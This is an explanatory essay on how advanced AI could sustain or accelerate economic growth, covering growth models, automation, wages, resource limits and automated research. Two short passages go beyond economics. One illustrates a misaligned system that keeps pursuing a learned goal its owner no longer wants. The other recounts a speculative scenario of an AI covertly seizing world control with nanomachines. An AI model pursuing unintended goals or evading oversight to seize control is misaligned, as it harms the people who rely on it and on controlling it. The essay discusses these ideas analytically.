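# How advanced AI and its goals could sustain, accelerate or redirect economic growth

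## What economic growth is, and how it depends on goals

Economic growth is a rise in the amount and quality of what a society produces. Economists usually track it through gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country, or the whole world, produces in a year, corrected for inflation. A loaf of bread counts at its full price, so the flour in it is not counted again. A new oven does count, because the baker keeps it. GDP is also called output, and the growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year.

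Artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most human work would affect growth in two ways. It would change how much an economy can produce, since people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train workers. It could also change what the economy produces and for whom, because that depends on what those who control resources want. Economists have modeled the effect on production in detail, but they tend to model these wants more simply, often as a single fixed number for the share of income that people save.

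### A small economy in numbers

On an imaginary island, 100 people work with ovens, mills and boats worth 300 units of goods. Economists call the people's work labour and the equipment capital. In one year the islanders produce 100 units. Employers pay 67 of these as wages, so the labour share is 67%, and the owners of the equipment receive the other 33. The islanders consume 79 units and save 21, which they invest by turning them into new equipment. Wear and tear (depreciation) destroys 5% of the old equipment, or 15 units, leaving a net increase in capital of 6 units, from 300 to 306.

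Over the same year the islanders learn better methods, so each worker now does what 1.02 workers did before. Economists call this an improvement in technology, meaning anything that lets the same inputs produce more. Capital and effective labour have now both grown by 2%. Growth models generally assume constant returns to scale, which means that if every input rises by some percentage, output rises by the same percentage. The island therefore produces 102 units the next year. In symbols, output is Y = F(AK, BL), where K is capital, L is labour, A measures how much each unit of capital can do, and B measures how much each worker can do. On the island, K and B have risen, while A and L have stayed the same.

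Growth accounting traces the 2% back to its sources by weighting the growth of each input by its share of income:

growth of output ≈ capital share × growth of effective capital + labour share × growth of effective labour

Capital contributes about 0.7 percentage points and better methods about 1.3. Without the better methods, the 6 extra units of equipment would have raised output by only 0.7%, and each later addition would have raised it less, since the same 100 people would be tending more machines. If the income shares stayed the same and the islanders kept saving 21%, output would rise slowly to about 118 units and then stop growing, because all their investment would go to replacing worn-out equipment. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, make the general point that accumulating capital cannot be the main source of long-run growth per person while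 labour remains scarce, so the main source has to be technology that makes workers more productive.

Growth also depends on how much the islanders save, which reflects how strongly they prefer bread now to ovens later. If they had saved 15 units and eaten the rest, capital would have stayed at 300 and output would have reached only 101.3.

The ceiling of 118 depends on an assumption about how well equipment can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase the relative quantity they buy of something when its relative price falls by 1%. Trammell and Korinek use food as an example. Food and other goods replace each other poorly, with an elasticity below one, so when food was much scarcer, its price was high enough that people spent a larger share of their income on it. The same is true of inputs to production. If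 the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output and takes a growing share of income. If it is above one, the plentiful input takes the growing share and can keep output rising. The island's ceiling assumes an elasticity of exactly one, and a lower value would reduce the ceiling.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) relies on evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today is no greater than one. It defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, without more workers.

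### Steady growth and the longer record

Rich economies have grown much as the island does. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor described regularities in their growth, two of which are now central to growth theory: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and labour receives a roughly constant share of output. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Over two centuries, that rate multiplies income about 29 times. Labour's share across the developed world has been around two thirds.

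Neither regularity is a law, and both have weakened slightly. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (2019) re-examines American and British data since the Second World War and confirms the broad pattern. But it also reports that growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and that labour's share of American income has fallen since 1990. Anyone claiming that AI has broken the pattern has to account for these earlier changes.

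Over a longer span, steady growth is the exception. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) estimates that the world economy doubled about every 3,000 years ten thousand years ago, every few hundred years until about 1700, and every 20 to 30 years since 1900. The early figures are rough. Davidson allows that growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, in which case it jumped late instead of accelerating smoothly. Either way, growth sped up with industrialisation.

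Economists disagree about why, which affects what to expect from AI. Some describe a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better farming and medicine then supported more people. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth levelled off. AI could restore the loop if AI systems produce ideas and the income from those ideas pays for more AI systems. Other economists describe industrialisation as a one-off shift, for instance away from production that depended on a fixed supply of land. Davidson, who gives the feedback loop an important role, concedes that the one-off accounts give less reason to expect a second acceleration. The pre-modern data are too poor to show which explanation is right.

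### How fast is fast

Small differences in the growth rate compound into very large ones. The table starts from the island's 100 units.

| Growth rate | Years to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 | 164 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 | 3,290 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 | 70,600 |

World output grows somewhat faster than output per person in the rich countries, because population is also growing and poorer countries are catching up. It grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add the condition that world output in a year must exceed 130%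 of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not qualify. Davidson illustrates the speed with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

Every row of the table shows exponential growth, in which the percentage stays fixed and each doubling takes as long as the one before. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman writes the two as

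exponential: dy/dt = s·y

hyperbolic: dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than zero

where y is output, s sets the pace and B is the strength with which size feeds back into the growth rate. Take an economy of size 1 with s at 2% and B at 1, so that the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, the one after that 6.25. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, fit into 50 years, and at that date the formula gives infinite output.

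Infinite output is physically impossible, so Trammell and Korinek treat growth curves that reach it as descriptions of a limited period, after which land, energy or some other input becomes scarce. They also describe a milder acceleration, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date.

A good fit to the past is weak evidence about when such a curve will end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year. Roodman's model, which includes random shocks and is fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that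 it could collapse as well as take off.

### Whose goals output serves

None of these rates measures whether growth is worth having. People usually think it is because buyers choose things they find useful. Our World in Data's *What is economic growth?* (2021) describes an economic good as something scarce that people produce for one another and that the person demanding it finds useful. People today decide what to buy, and they or the firms and governments acting for them decide how much to invest, so rising output roughly tracks what people want and can pay for. Rich collectors' bids for paintings can support a whole trade even while hungry people without money add nothing to measured demand.

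GDP is an imperfect record even of what people produce. Statisticians draw a "production boundary" around the activities that count. Making one's own toast falls outside it, and so does friendship, which nobody can produce for sale. Accounting systems have differed on whether to count soup made from home-grown tomatoes. GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, although no money changes hands. It also includes cigarettes, at the price smokers pay for them. Output therefore already differs from human welfare, and AI would widen or narrow that gap.

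For most people, income is a means to other ends. Philosophers and AI researchers call a goal instrumental if an agent pursues it because it helps to reach another goal, and final if the agent pursues it for its own sake. For a parent who works overtime to pay for a child's schooling, money is an instrumental goal and the child's flourishing is perhaps a final one. Growth is instrumental for nearly everyone who favours it. Once an instrumental goal has served its purpose, there is no more reason to pursue it, so the final goals of those who control capital affect how long and how fast they will want to accumulate more.

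An AI system's "goal" can mean the outcome it reliably steers toward when circumstances change, which need not imply feelings or consciousness. Misalignment is a difference between the goal a system pursues and the one its developers or users intend. Suppose a baker on the island asks a system to make the bakery prosper, but the system has learned to maximise the number of loaves. While customers are short of bread, the two goals coincide and nobody notices the difference. Once everyone has enough, the system keeps buying flour to make more loaves, even though this no longer helps the bakery.

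An AI system may be a tool for its owner's goals, or it may act on goals of its own. A tool can still be highly autonomous. It may run a business for months and make thousands of decisions, much as a fund manager does for clients, but the owner's goals determine the purpose of the work, and the owner can stop it. In the island's accounts, such a system counts as capital, like the ovens. A system that acts on its own goals chooses ends as well as means. If it also controls resources, it takes over the choice between consuming and investing, which the islanders made when they ate 79 units and invested 21. Legal ownership does not determine which kind a system is, because a company could own a misaligned system that steered the company's money toward something no one there wanted.

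### Three possibilities

Output per person may keep growing at its historical rate of around 2% a year. AI would then sustain growth as earlier technologies such as electricity and computers did, and labour would keep roughly its present share of income.

Economic growth may instead accelerate to 15% or 30% a year if AI becomes transformative. As long as people still own the capital and do the buying, the additional output would satisfy somebody's wants, though possibly those of far fewer people if wages shrink to a very small share of income.

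The remaining possibility is that output stops tracking goals, which could happen in two opposite ways. In the first, output grows but serves nobody. New equipment counts toward GDP in the year it is built, whether or not it ever produces anything a person can use, and its buyers might even be machines. If the island's machines learned to build one another, and whoever controlled them put 95 of every 100 units of output into more machines for no further purpose, measured output could grow rapidly while the islanders ate no better.

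Goals can also be met without growth. A family that replaces a paid tutor with an almost free AI system may be better off, but the tutor's fee drops out of GDP unless the family spends the money on something else. An owner who has everything he wants may stop investing. An AI system with a modest final goal might also need few resources, although the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

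A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* imagines an extreme case in which an AI system aims to seize control of the world with self-replicating nanomachines. If the quickest way is to earn money, buy computing power and pay people to build the machines, a burst of growth comes first. If it is quicker to break into laboratory equipment unnoticed, growth looks normal beforehand. The scenario is pure speculation, but it shows that the same final goal can produce explosive growth or none, depending on which route is quicker, and this holds for less extreme goals too. The commenter also asks whether the nanomachines would count as GDP. By the ordinary definition they would not, since nobody would be buying them.

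## Growth when machines can do all the work of production

On the island, saving alone could not keep output growing, because every new oven or boat had to share the same 100 people. That ceiling disappears if machines can do everything people do, including building and repairing more machines. Trammell and Korinek, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, begin with the extreme case, in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers:

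Y = AK + BL

K is now the number of machines, and L is the number of people. A is what one machine produces in a year, and B is what one person produces. Because output includes new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose A is 1, so 100 machines produce 100 units, and each unit can be consumed or installed as a new machine. The owners save 25 units and install them. Five old machines wear out, so the year ends with 120. The next year the owners install 30 of the 120 units produced, 6 machines wear out, and 144 remain.

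growth of the machine stock = saving rate × A − depreciation rate = 0.25 × 1 − 0.05 = 20%

Growth stays at 20% without new inventions or a growing population, because the thousandth machine is as productive as the first. This requires A to be high enough. With the same saving and wear, if each machine built less than a fifth of a machine a year, the output saved would not replace the machines that wear out.

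If the economy also has 100 people who make one unit each and spend everything they earn, total output grows by only 10% in the first year, from 200 to 220. Growth then approaches 20% because the machines soon make up most of the economy. The labour share falls from half to 14% after ten years and 1% after twenty-five, although each person still earns one unit.

Growth accelerates if engineers also improve the machines. If A rises by 2% a year, it reaches 2 after 35 years, and the machine stock then grows by 45% a year. The growth rate keeps rising, but more slowly than in hyperbolic growth. Trammell and Korinek expect firms to spend their research money on this kind of improvement, because using better machines no longer requires workers.

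The result does not depend on this particular equation. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson altered a wide range of models designed to explain steady growth so that capital could substitute very effectively for labour. The altered models typically predict explosive growth.

### What happens to wages

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if total income grows fast enough. In the example, wages stood still because the machines were exact replacements for people. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade and the natives' total pay rises, although natives who do the same work as the newcomers may lose. So if machines are imperfect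 substitutes for people, with an elasticity of substitution above one but finite, wages rise quickly even as the labour share falls to zero.

The comparison no longer holds when robots and people compete for the same capital. A builder is more productive with a crane, but if better robots make it more profitable to turn steel into robots than into cranes, the builder has worse tools and lower pay. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which robots alone make some goods and people with equipment make others. When equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

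People may also pay more for some services because a human provides them. Korinek has suggested that work in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI could survive full automation. Total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero since engines replaced them, but theory cannot predict what such old-fashioned services will cost.

In one special case, machines can build machines but still need people to make consumer goods. If capital's share in consumer goods is a third and machines multiply by 20% a year, consumption grows by about 7% a year and labour keeps its share of the income from those goods. This result requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in that sector to be exactly one. If it were lower, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made workers more productive, however many machines there were.

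### From complement to replacement

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, but *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) shows how the same steady progress could later cut them. The paper models an economy with ordinary computers, which make people more productive, and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Both get cheaper at the same rate. At first an intelligent machine costs more than the wages it would save, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Once the price has fallen far enough, investors build as many as the economy can employ. From then on, wages cannot stay above the cost of a machine that does the same work, so they fall as fast as computer prices do.

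Hanson gives labour a weight of 25% in production, ordinary computers 2% and other capital 50%. He leaves the weights short of 100%, so that doubling every input less than doubles output, which makes his estimate more cautious. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years. His formula is

growth = (technology growth + labour weight × population growth + computer weight × rate of price fall) ÷ (1 − other capital weight − computer weight)

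Before the switch, this gives growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. After it, labour's 25% weight passes to the computers, raising theirs to 27%, and growth rises to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs that only humans can do, with a weight of 5%, it doubles every 27 months.

Most of the jump comes from the assumed fall in prices. Hanson based that assumption on computer hardware, which had long been getting cheaper much faster than other goods, but a robot also needs motors, joints and metal. If the machines that replace workers got cheaper by only 5% a year, the same formula would give about 10% growth. A variant in which technology improves with production experience is even more sensitive to its inputs. Lowering labour's weight in that variant from 25% to 24.1% shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The exact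 growth rate therefore deserves little trust.

Hanson also defended the plausibility of very fast growth by citing his 1998 extrapolation of economic history. Its median date for when the economy would start doubling every one to two years was around 2025, but growth that year was ordinary. The extrapolation therefore no longer supports his model, though this does not refute the model, which describes what happens once machines can do most jobs.

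In a version of the model with many kinds of jobs, ranked by people's advantage over computers, the switch can be fast. If that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Wages might then fall below what a person needs to live on. Income per person could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant fraction of the capital, so owning capital would matter far more than it does while most people live on wages.

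Trammell and Korinek, building on Hanson and on a 2023 model by Sasaki, show that rising wages would eventually make full automation profitable even if robots never got cheaper. Owners of capital can buy either equipment for people to use or robots to replace them. As equipment accumulates, workers become more productive and more expensive, so replacing one with a robot saves more money. If a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, robots become worthwhile once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that can replace one worker.

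This makes an eventual switch likely as long as someone can build such a robot at any finite cost and ordinary growth continues until then, but the timing is largely open. If equipment per worker first had to increase tenfold, that would take 116 years at 2% growth a year.

### How quickly real equipment could copy itself

Hanson assumed that new capital becomes productive as soon as investors pay for it. In practice, a robot factory needs steel, electricity and a building, and producing those requires other factories. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimated the fastest the economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion, assuming full automation but no other new technology. He used American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

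The table shows how long output takes to double as he adds further costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. The right-hand column assumes round-the-clock operation, as in a wartime emergency, with pauses for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Plants run as now | Plants run as in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
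| Dearer mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even the slowest figure, three years, means growth of about 26% a year, just under the threshold for explosive growth. Robots have surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but the mines and power stations needed to build and run it would take much longer to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes from the return on buying robots that their effective number could double within months. That is plausible while robots are few and wages are high. Later, the rest of industry would have to grow as fast as the number of robots, and each robot would earn less as more of them competed.

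Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that automated factories could copy themselves in about a year with current physical technology. They expect an earlier stage in which AI systems direct human workers, and argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Binder's rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he estimates that the change would take several years, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. He measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices needed for the conversion would change drastically.

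In the LessWrong discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could hold back the whole expansion because chipmakers depend on a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that producers could compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry, but he said he had not studied the point in detail. His tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. A note posted with Forethought's (2026) podcast interview with him criticizes his work more broadly, saying that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

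*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates growth in ordinary robot manufacturing, which describes the humanoid industry today, from growth in which robots do most of the work of making robots. Rising robot sales would not show that the second kind of growth had begun, because conventional factories could turn out billions of robots. It could also begin while robots were few, if a small number of them ran the whole chain of production.

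### Land and other fixed inputs

Machines cannot build everything. Economists usually call an input in fixed supply "land", which can stand for minerals and energy sources as well. The simplest way to include it is to assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between land and everything else, so that land keeps a constant share of income. If a is the share of the inputs that people can reproduce, growth accounting gives

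growth of output = technology growth + a × growth of reproducible inputs

Land contributes nothing, because it does not grow. If owners invest a constant share of output, the stock of machines eventually grows at the same rate as output, so the same growth rate g appears on both sides:

g = technology growth + a × g

g = technology growth ÷ (1 − a)

Before full automation, capital is the only reproducible input, and it earns about 33% of income. Technology growth of 1% a year then produces output growth of 1.5%. With full automation, machines also earn labour's share. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so the reproducible share rises to about 95%, and the same 1% technology growth produces output growth of 20%. Better technology raises output by 1%, which lets the economy build 1% more machines, which raise output by a further 0.95%, and so on, until the total increase reaches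 20%.

Land changes the long-run result. If technology stands still, growth fades, whereas without land as a constraint machines could sustain 20% growth. Steady technological improvement now produces steady growth rather than accelerating growth. But this effect builds up slowly. With a land share of 5%, a thousandfold increase in machines reduces the output of each by only 29%. In the earlier example, the machine stock would then still be growing by about 13% a year without any new technology.

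The effect on workers is worse. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines can replace people perfectly and technology improves both equally, wages stop growing, because a person can earn no more than a machine that does the same job on the same crowded land. If only the machines improve, wages fall. Wages can still rise if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, even if they are close ones. For example, if land's share of income is 5% and only machines improve, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20.

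### How far energy and materials allow

Natural resources may be important even though they earn a small share of income, just as water is cheap until there is a drought. Physical quantities better indicate how much room is left for growth. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase energy capture about 3,000 times, and solar power elsewhere in the solar system about a billion times more. The table shows how long each would last if energy use grew at a constant rate.

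| Growth of energy use | Years to 3,000 times today's use | Further years to a billion times that |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 270 | 700 |
| 15% a year | 57 | 148 |
| 20% a year | 44 | 114 |
| Doubling every year | 12 | 30 |

At 20% growth, energy use would therefore equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in less than half a century. More efficient machines would delay this, but at that growth rate even a tenfold gain in efficiency adds only about 13 years. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that any sustained growth in energy demand uses up the Earth's resources surprisingly soon, even counting solar power and nuclear fusion. They expect AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, and they write in their summary that this shrinks timelines from several millennia to decades. That overstates their own result, because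 they find that the time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a fivefold rise in growth would cut it only to a fifth.

Beyond the Sun, growth is limited by how fast an economy can spread through space. Even expanding at the speed of light, it would fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years the volume would be growing by only 0.3% a year.

Long before that, the speed of building power plants would matter. *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives a ceiling on growth from the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar panel that needs 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days, so an economy running on such panels could grow by at most about 10% a day. With a payback time of one year, energy supply could double at most about every eight months, even if everything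 else were free.

Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building the capital for a fourfold expansion by today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. He thinks coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy running entirely on nuclear power, or on solar power with four hours of battery storage, would double every 1.4 to 1.5 years at the costs expected for 2030, compared with 0.9 years on today's fuels. These doubling times leave out construction delays and consumption, so the fossil-fuel allowance in the earlier table looks too small for a fully electric economy. Binder also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough.

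Metals are less of a problem in his calculation. Over the first several doublings, poorer ores would increase the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc two to three times, but this would barely slow growth because mining is such a small part of the economy. Rare-earth metals are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so with enough energy miners could keep extracting them. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) objects to counting total quantities, because totals ignore how concentrated a resource is and how fast nature renews it. For example, one of Binder's readers calculated that extracting today's annual production of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would have to find substitutes for much of that gold and silver.

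If natural resources were fixed in supply and hard to replace, they would eventually stop growth, but this could come only after two decades that transformed the economy. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is one half, that resources start with 5% of income, and that technology stands still. With the saving and depreciation rates of the earlier example, output grows by 19% in the first year. It reaches five times its starting level after about ten years and ten times after about twenty, when resources account for half of all income. It eventually levels off at about sixteen times its starting level.

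Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that energy and other inputs replace each other poorly over short periods but much better over long ones. They suggest that resources have stayed cheap only because people kept finding ways to use them more productively. If resources remain hard to replace, output can eventually grow only as fast as the methods for using them improve. In the example, growth slows from the start because technology never changes. If machines also take over research, they expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period and to begin slowing only once resources have become much scarcer relative to everything else.

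## Growth when machines do the research

In the examples so far, technology either stood still or improved at a given rate. In reality someone has to discover each improvement, and machines that could do this work would change the rate itself. Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into it. Charles Jones introduced the standard version in 1995:

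growth of technology = c × R^λ ÷ T^β

R is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. T is the level of technology, and c is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is probably lower, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant rate. Economists call models with β above zero semi-endogenous. In these models, steady growth requires ever more research effort.

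The ratio λ/β gives the returns to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort rises by 1% and stays there. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. At that value, each time technology doubles, keeping its growth rate constant takes eight times as many researchers. The estimate does not determine λ and β separately, since both could be high or both low. Returns also vary widely between industries.

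### Growth without more researchers

If the number of researchers grows steadily, technology settles at a rate proportional to it:

growth of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth in the number of researchers

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population while a rising share of people take up research, but that share cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, population growth of 1% a year supports technology growth of only a third of a percent a year.

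The table shows how technology would develop from a level of 1 and an initial growth rate of 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.

| Number of researchers | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% a year | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Stays constant | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.53 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls to 0.25% after a century. If the number shrinks, the level of technology never rises above 1.59. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones found that knowledge and income per person likewise level off as a population keeps shrinking.

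The world may therefore need AI researchers just to maintain its present growth rate. In the example, research effort has to grow by 3% a year, and computing power has been growing much faster. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. The calculation relies on a rough estimate that the brain performs 10^15 computations a second.

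### Automated research with human production

Suppose that machines replace researchers but production still needs people. Output then grows with technology and the number of workers, and the stock of machines grows with output, so doubling technology doubles the number of machines available for research. With returns of one third, however, technology that has doubled needs eight times the research effort to keep growing at the same rate. The population therefore still has to quadruple to provide the remaining factor of four.

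Without automation, the population would have to grow eightfold for each doubling of technology. Automating research therefore raises long-run technology growth from a third to a half of population growth:

growth of technology = λ ÷ (β − λ) × population growth

For a population growing by 1% a year, this raises growth from 0.33% to 0.5%, which is far from explosive. If the population is constant, growth still fades.

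Growth could be much faster during the transition than in the long run. Information-processing equipment takes up less than 2% of American output, so investors could expand automated research a great deal before the need for workers to build more chips held it back. For example, if they permanently increased the share of capital used for research tenfold, technology would eventually be about three times as advanced as it would otherwise be, and would improve unusually fast in the meantime. Trammell and Korinek point out that such a burst could also bring forward the invention of machines that can take over production, which might make its effect on growth permanent.

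### When research and production reinforce each other

If machines contribute to both research and production, better technology produces more output, which pays for more machines, which improve technology further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Take an economy with a fixed population and a fixed supply of land, where α is capital's share of income:

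Y = T × K^α

As before, capital eventually grows in line with output, so K is proportional to T × K^α. Solving for K shows how much capital a given level of technology supports:

K is proportional to T^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Machines enter the idea production function with an exponent ξ (xi), which equals λ if they do all the research and is lower if people still do part of it. The growth of technology is then proportional to K^ξ ÷ T^β. Substituting for K gives

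growth of technology is proportional to T^(ξ ÷ (1 − α) − β)

If this exponent is positive, every advance makes the next one come faster, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is therefore

ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β

The left side measures how much an improvement in technology speeds up research by making more machines affordable, and the right side measures how much it slows research by using up the easier ideas.

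With fully automated research and returns of one third, growth is hyperbolic only if 1 ÷ (1 − α) exceeds 3. Capital must therefore earn more than two thirds of income, about twice its present share. Under full automation it would earn 95%, which would raise 1 ÷ (1 − α) to 20 and make growth hyperbolic even if ξ were only a fifth of λ. Land kept growth steady in the earlier example only because technology was improving at a steady rate.

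Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that semi-endogenous models generally produce explosive growth once an economy can expand its labour supply by reinvesting output. They also argue that these models explain economic history relatively well, though they acknowledge that good evidence is hard to get.

### Why AI researchers might get higher returns

The estimate of one third is for human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. One is that the average ability of researchers probably fell as a larger share of people went into research. With AI, a laboratory could instead run many copies of its best researcher. In a 2024 working paper that Trammell and Korinek cite, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that returns would be about three fifths without the decline in ability. At that value, automating research alone would raise technology growth to one and a half times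 population growth.

AI could also raise λ by making research teams better integrated. A larger research budget mostly pays for more people, whose brains exchange information slowly, but a larger computing budget can pay for a larger system that processes more of a problem at once. If progress comes from combining existing ideas, such a system might also find combinations too large for a person to consider, which would lower β. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been reliably estimated.

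Past returns in chips and software give more direct evidence. The efficiency of semiconductors doubled roughly every 18 months while the number of researchers working on them grew a fifth as fast, which implies returns of about 5. That estimate is too high if the industry benefited from discoveries made elsewhere. In software, the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has taken somewhat longer than a year to double, so returns appear to be above 1.

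### Feedback through software and chips

Returns above 1 in software would be especially important because better software directly increases the number of AI researchers. If a laboratory's programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. With a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research, the idea production function becomes

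growth of software efficiency is proportional to T^(λ − β)

where T is now the level of software. Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, even though the economy has not built a single new chip.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months.

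Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison of growth rates as the conventional test of whether the loop explodes. But the comparison gives only the ratio of λ to β, and the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them. Suppose that returns are 1.5 and software efficiency is initially doubling every year. The formula then reaches infinity in about 5 years if λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, but takes 29 years if λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1. If many AI researchers cannot work effectively in parallel, an explosion could therefore be much slower than expected from the historical growth rates.

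A software loop may also depend on continued growth in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. This may be because many new methods are useful only with more computing power, in which case progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall. Or researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips, in which case they might find other methods if the supply stopped growing.

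AI could also speed up the development of better chips and the construction of chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* subjectively estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops are more likely to accelerate together than any one of them is alone. Suppose returns are 0.6 in software and 0.6 in chip design, too low for either to accelerate alone. Progress in each field increases the number of AI researchers available to both, so the returns add up to 1.2 and progress in both accelerates.

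In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine such links between research fields with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the combined loops outweigh the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate software research completely and research in other fields by only 5%. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

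### What could hold automated research back

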